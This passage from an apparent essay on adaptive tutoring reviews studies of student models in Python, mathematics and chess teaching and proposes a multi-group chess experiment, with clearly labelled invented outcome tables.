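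Beginners benefited most, gaining 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. The difference just missed statistical significance. If it is real, it fits the contrast between Go professionals, who improved without any student model, and chess novices, who choose badly for themselves.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time and made more attempts. In the statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for essentially the whole gain. A student model may therefore work partly by motivating practice, since well-chosen problems could keep a learner working. However, the study did not assign effort at random, and Chung and colleagues don't claim the analysis proves that effort caused the gain.

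Another possible explanation is that the adaptive program gave harder problems on average, and a fixed order of harder problems might have worked equally well. Chung and colleagues argue against this with a pilot study that assigned difficulty at random. But that comparison had only 28 students, and its estimate was so imprecise that a large benefit from harder problems remains possible. The trial therefore separates the effect of the student model from the effects of the lessons and the chatbot, but not completely from the effect of difficulty.

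Chung and colleagues list about 30 earlier trials, which had mixed results. Five compared an adaptive choice of problems with rising difficulty or another simple rule, using test scores as the outcome. None found a significant difference, but they were small, with 69 to 212 students each. By a standard calculation, a trial with 212 students has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Each of the five would usually have missed an effect of 0.15. Two arithmetic and mathematics trials with young children compared an adaptive program with a sequence designed by human experts. The one with 265 children found a significant advantage for the adaptive program, and the one with 400 had mixed results. Adaptive selection also beat random order fairly often, though random order is easier to beat.

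The results also depend on the subject being taught. Adaptive programs have done best with flashcards, beating the alternative in 11 of 14 studies up to 2019. Each foreign word is a separate item, and psychologists have good models of how people forget. These programs have done worst with topics that build on one another, such as fractions, where no study in that period found a clear advantage. Chess involves both kinds of learning. Tactical patterns such as forks and pins are a little like vocabulary, and a program could schedule them for review similarly. Planning in the middlegame is probably closer to fractions, because it depends on dozens of other skills.

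Some adaptive programs let a learner move on after three correct answers in a row. With the invented numbers from the knight-fork example, the estimate would rise to 0.775 after one correct answer, 0.945 after two and 0.989 after three, so a program that required 95% certainty would follow the same rule. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested mathematics practice built around that target. More students reached three in a row, but this alone did not improve their results on a delayed test, so meeting a program's criterion for knowing something is evidently different from remembering it. Delayed results looked better when the routine included an AI tutor, though the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practiced.

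A tutor can also learn which lessons work without estimating what anyone knows. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a program that assigns activities in an online course without skill labels or earlier data on the course. It did better than two simpler strategies when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. With enough learners, a chess site could do the same and measure the value of each lesson directly, but it would give many people poor lessons while it learned which ones worked.

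Improving a tutor's model of the student or the game also does little for students who rarely use the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education website Khan Academy. The gains were similar to those from the site's ordinary practice without AI. Most students tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake.

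The studies differ in whether they included a student model and whether its effect can be isolated:

| Study | Learners | What differed | Student model | Can its effect be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaessler and Piezunka | Tournament chess players | Access to chess computers | None beyond a chosen level | No |
| Shin and colleagues, Choi and colleagues | Go professionals | Before and after superhuman programs | None | No |
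| Chess-club trial | 216 club members | A button revealing the best move | Calibrated engine, in both groups | No |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 students of Python | The order of problems | Detailed, in one group | Mostly, except from difficulty |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Mathematics students | Practice to three in a row, with or without AI | A simple rule | Yes, for the rule |

*Experience Beats Analysis*, an article on AI chess coaching, mentions a randomized experiment at the University of British Columbia in which lessons built from players' own mistakes worked better than generic ones. If this is accurate, it would be direct evidence from chess that at least a crude model of the student helps teaching. But the article gives no sample size, measure of improvement or reference, so the claim deserves little weight until someone can check it.

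### An experiment that would separate the two models

A trial that compared the two models directly would need four groups of learners. Two groups would get corrections from Stockfish at full strength, and two from a weaker engine that is better than the learners but sometimes wrong. In each pair, one group would practice positions chosen by a student model, and the other would practice positions from the mistakes the engine scored as worst. Everyone would play the same number of games, study the same number of positions and have the same access to hints, since the chess-club trial found a large effect from hints alone.

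The trial would also need a check on difficulty, which Chung and colleagues lacked. A fifth group could receive positions that the student model had chosen for someone else with the same rating. If this group did as well as people who received positions chosen for them, matching positions to a player's level would be enough, and modelling the individual in more detail would add nothing.

The main test should come weeks after the training, without any help, and should use both new positions and games against people. A strong engine should score every group's moves, including those of the groups that trained with the weaker engine. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) similarly compares tests from before and after training in noughts and crosses, where the later questions were rotated or flipped versions of the earlier ones. Rotation doesn't work in chess because pawns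 move in only one direction, and a reflected position might still be familiar, so new positions that call for the same idea would be a better test.

The invented results below show five possible outcomes. Each figure shows how much a learner's average loss per position fell, in percentage points of winning chances.

| Outcome | Weaker engine only | Weaker engine and student model | Stockfish only | Stockfish and student model |
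|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Outcome A would mean that the weaker engine was already good enough for these learners and that developers should work on the student model. This seems the most likely result for beginners, whose mistakes even a modest engine can correct. Outcome B would mean that accurate answers matter and this student model adds nothing to them, perhaps because it predicts behavior rather than learning. Outcome C would mean that the engine and the student model contribute equally and independently.

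Outcome D would mean that each model is effective only when paired with the other. This is plausible if the student model picks subtle positions, where a weaker engine is most likely to give the wrong answer. Outcome E would suggest that students improve through practice, whatever the program adds. To confirm this, the researchers would need another group that only played games. Without it, they could not tell whether any of the feedback had helped.

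A model of the student could also improve results during training but make no difference weeks later. It would then be useful to a partner or an assistant, but not to a teacher. Or it could make results worse during training and better later, since harder practice often looks less effective at the time.

Even outcome C would show only that adding one particular student model helped as much as one particular improvement to the engine. Improving the engine would matter more if it were wrong more often. A fair comparison might be the cost of each improvement, which favors the engine because Stockfish is free.

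The main obstacle is the number of learners needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from either model, the four groups would need about 1,400 learners in total. If the effect of one model depended on the other, as in outcome D, detecting a dependence of the same size would take about 5,600. A pre-test that explained half of the variation between learners would halve both numbers. The chess-club trial had 216 participants.

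A chess site could start with the easier half of the experiment, giving everyone Stockfish and varying only the choice of positions. That would measure what a student model adds to the tools players already have. A sample of 1,400 learners is small for a site where people play 86 million rated games in a month, but getting them to practice for several weeks and then return for a test would be difficult.
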